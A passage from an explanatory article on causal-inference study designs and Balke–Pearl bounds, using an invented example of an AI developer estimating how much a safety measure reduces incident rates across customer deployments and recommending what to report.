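A developer that expects to face this decision could instead include a compulsory group from the start. Kennedy and colleagues mention a related design, the doubly randomised preference trial, which randomises people either to choose their treatment or to have it assigned. If one random group can choose freely and another must have the measure, the compulsory group's incident rate in the pessimistic scenario is 9.8%. Always-takers contribute 0.2 points of that, so the other 90% of deployments have a rate of 9.6 / 0.90, or 10.7%.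 In the free group, deployments with the measure off have a rate of 12.7%. The measure would therefore lower the rate by 2 points among customers who would not choose it unprompted. This calculation combines compliers with never-takers, so it suits a developer that is considering a requirement without sending a message first. The design also imposes the measure on many more customers than the trial with 1,000 never-takers.

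None of these designs helps much with rare incidents. If never-takers had an incident rate of 0.13%, a compulsory group of 1,000 would have about one incident on average without the measure. The developer would instead have to test the measure on the kinds of traffic that never-takers produce. It could recreate their typical tasks in an isolated environment, attack the system with the measure on and off, and count how many attacks succeed. Using real customers' traffic would require their permission, which refusers may not give.

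Test results can tighten the bounds. Suppose tests show that the measure stops at most 40% of attacks on tasks like the never-takers', and real attacks are similar to those tested. The never-takers' incident rate could then fall by at most 6 points, from 15% to 9%. If the measure also never causes an incident, requiring it everywhere would lower the overall rate by between 1.2 and 4.8 points, instead of between 1.2 and 10.2. But attackers may adapt, and operators who resent the measure may look for ways around it, which a fixed set of tests would not capture.

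For the common incidents in the invented example, the best plan is probably to send the message first and then run the small compulsory trial among the deployments that still refuse. The message study takes few resources, shows whether the measure works anywhere and identifies the refusers. For rare or catastrophic incidents, the developer should focus on testing instead.

### What to report

A report on the invented message study would contain at least these results:

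| Result | In the invented example |
|---|---|
| Effect of the encouragement | −1.2 points, with a 95% interval from −1.6 to −0.8 |
| First stage | 30 points, from 10% to 40% uptake |
| Complier effect | −4.0 points, from 8% to 4%, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to −2.7 |
| Complier profile | 20% use live browsing, against 51% of all deployments |
| Never-takers' incident rate | 15% without the measure, among 60% of deployments |
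| Bounds on requiring the measure, compared with no message | −10.2 to +49.8 points, or −10.2 to −1.2 if it never causes an incident |

The developer should also report the exact message, when it was sent, and the incident rates in both halves as well as the difference between them. It should put any extrapolation in a separate row with its assumption beside it, and report the instrument's sharpness next to the first stage if it plans to apply the result to a recognisable group of customers.

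The bounds take only a few lines of arithmetic for a single message. For more complicated studies, MRCIEU's free software *bpbounds* calculates Balke and Pearl's bounds when the outcome and treatment each have two values and the instrument has two or three. Three instrument values are enough for a study comparing no message, a message, and a message with a credit.
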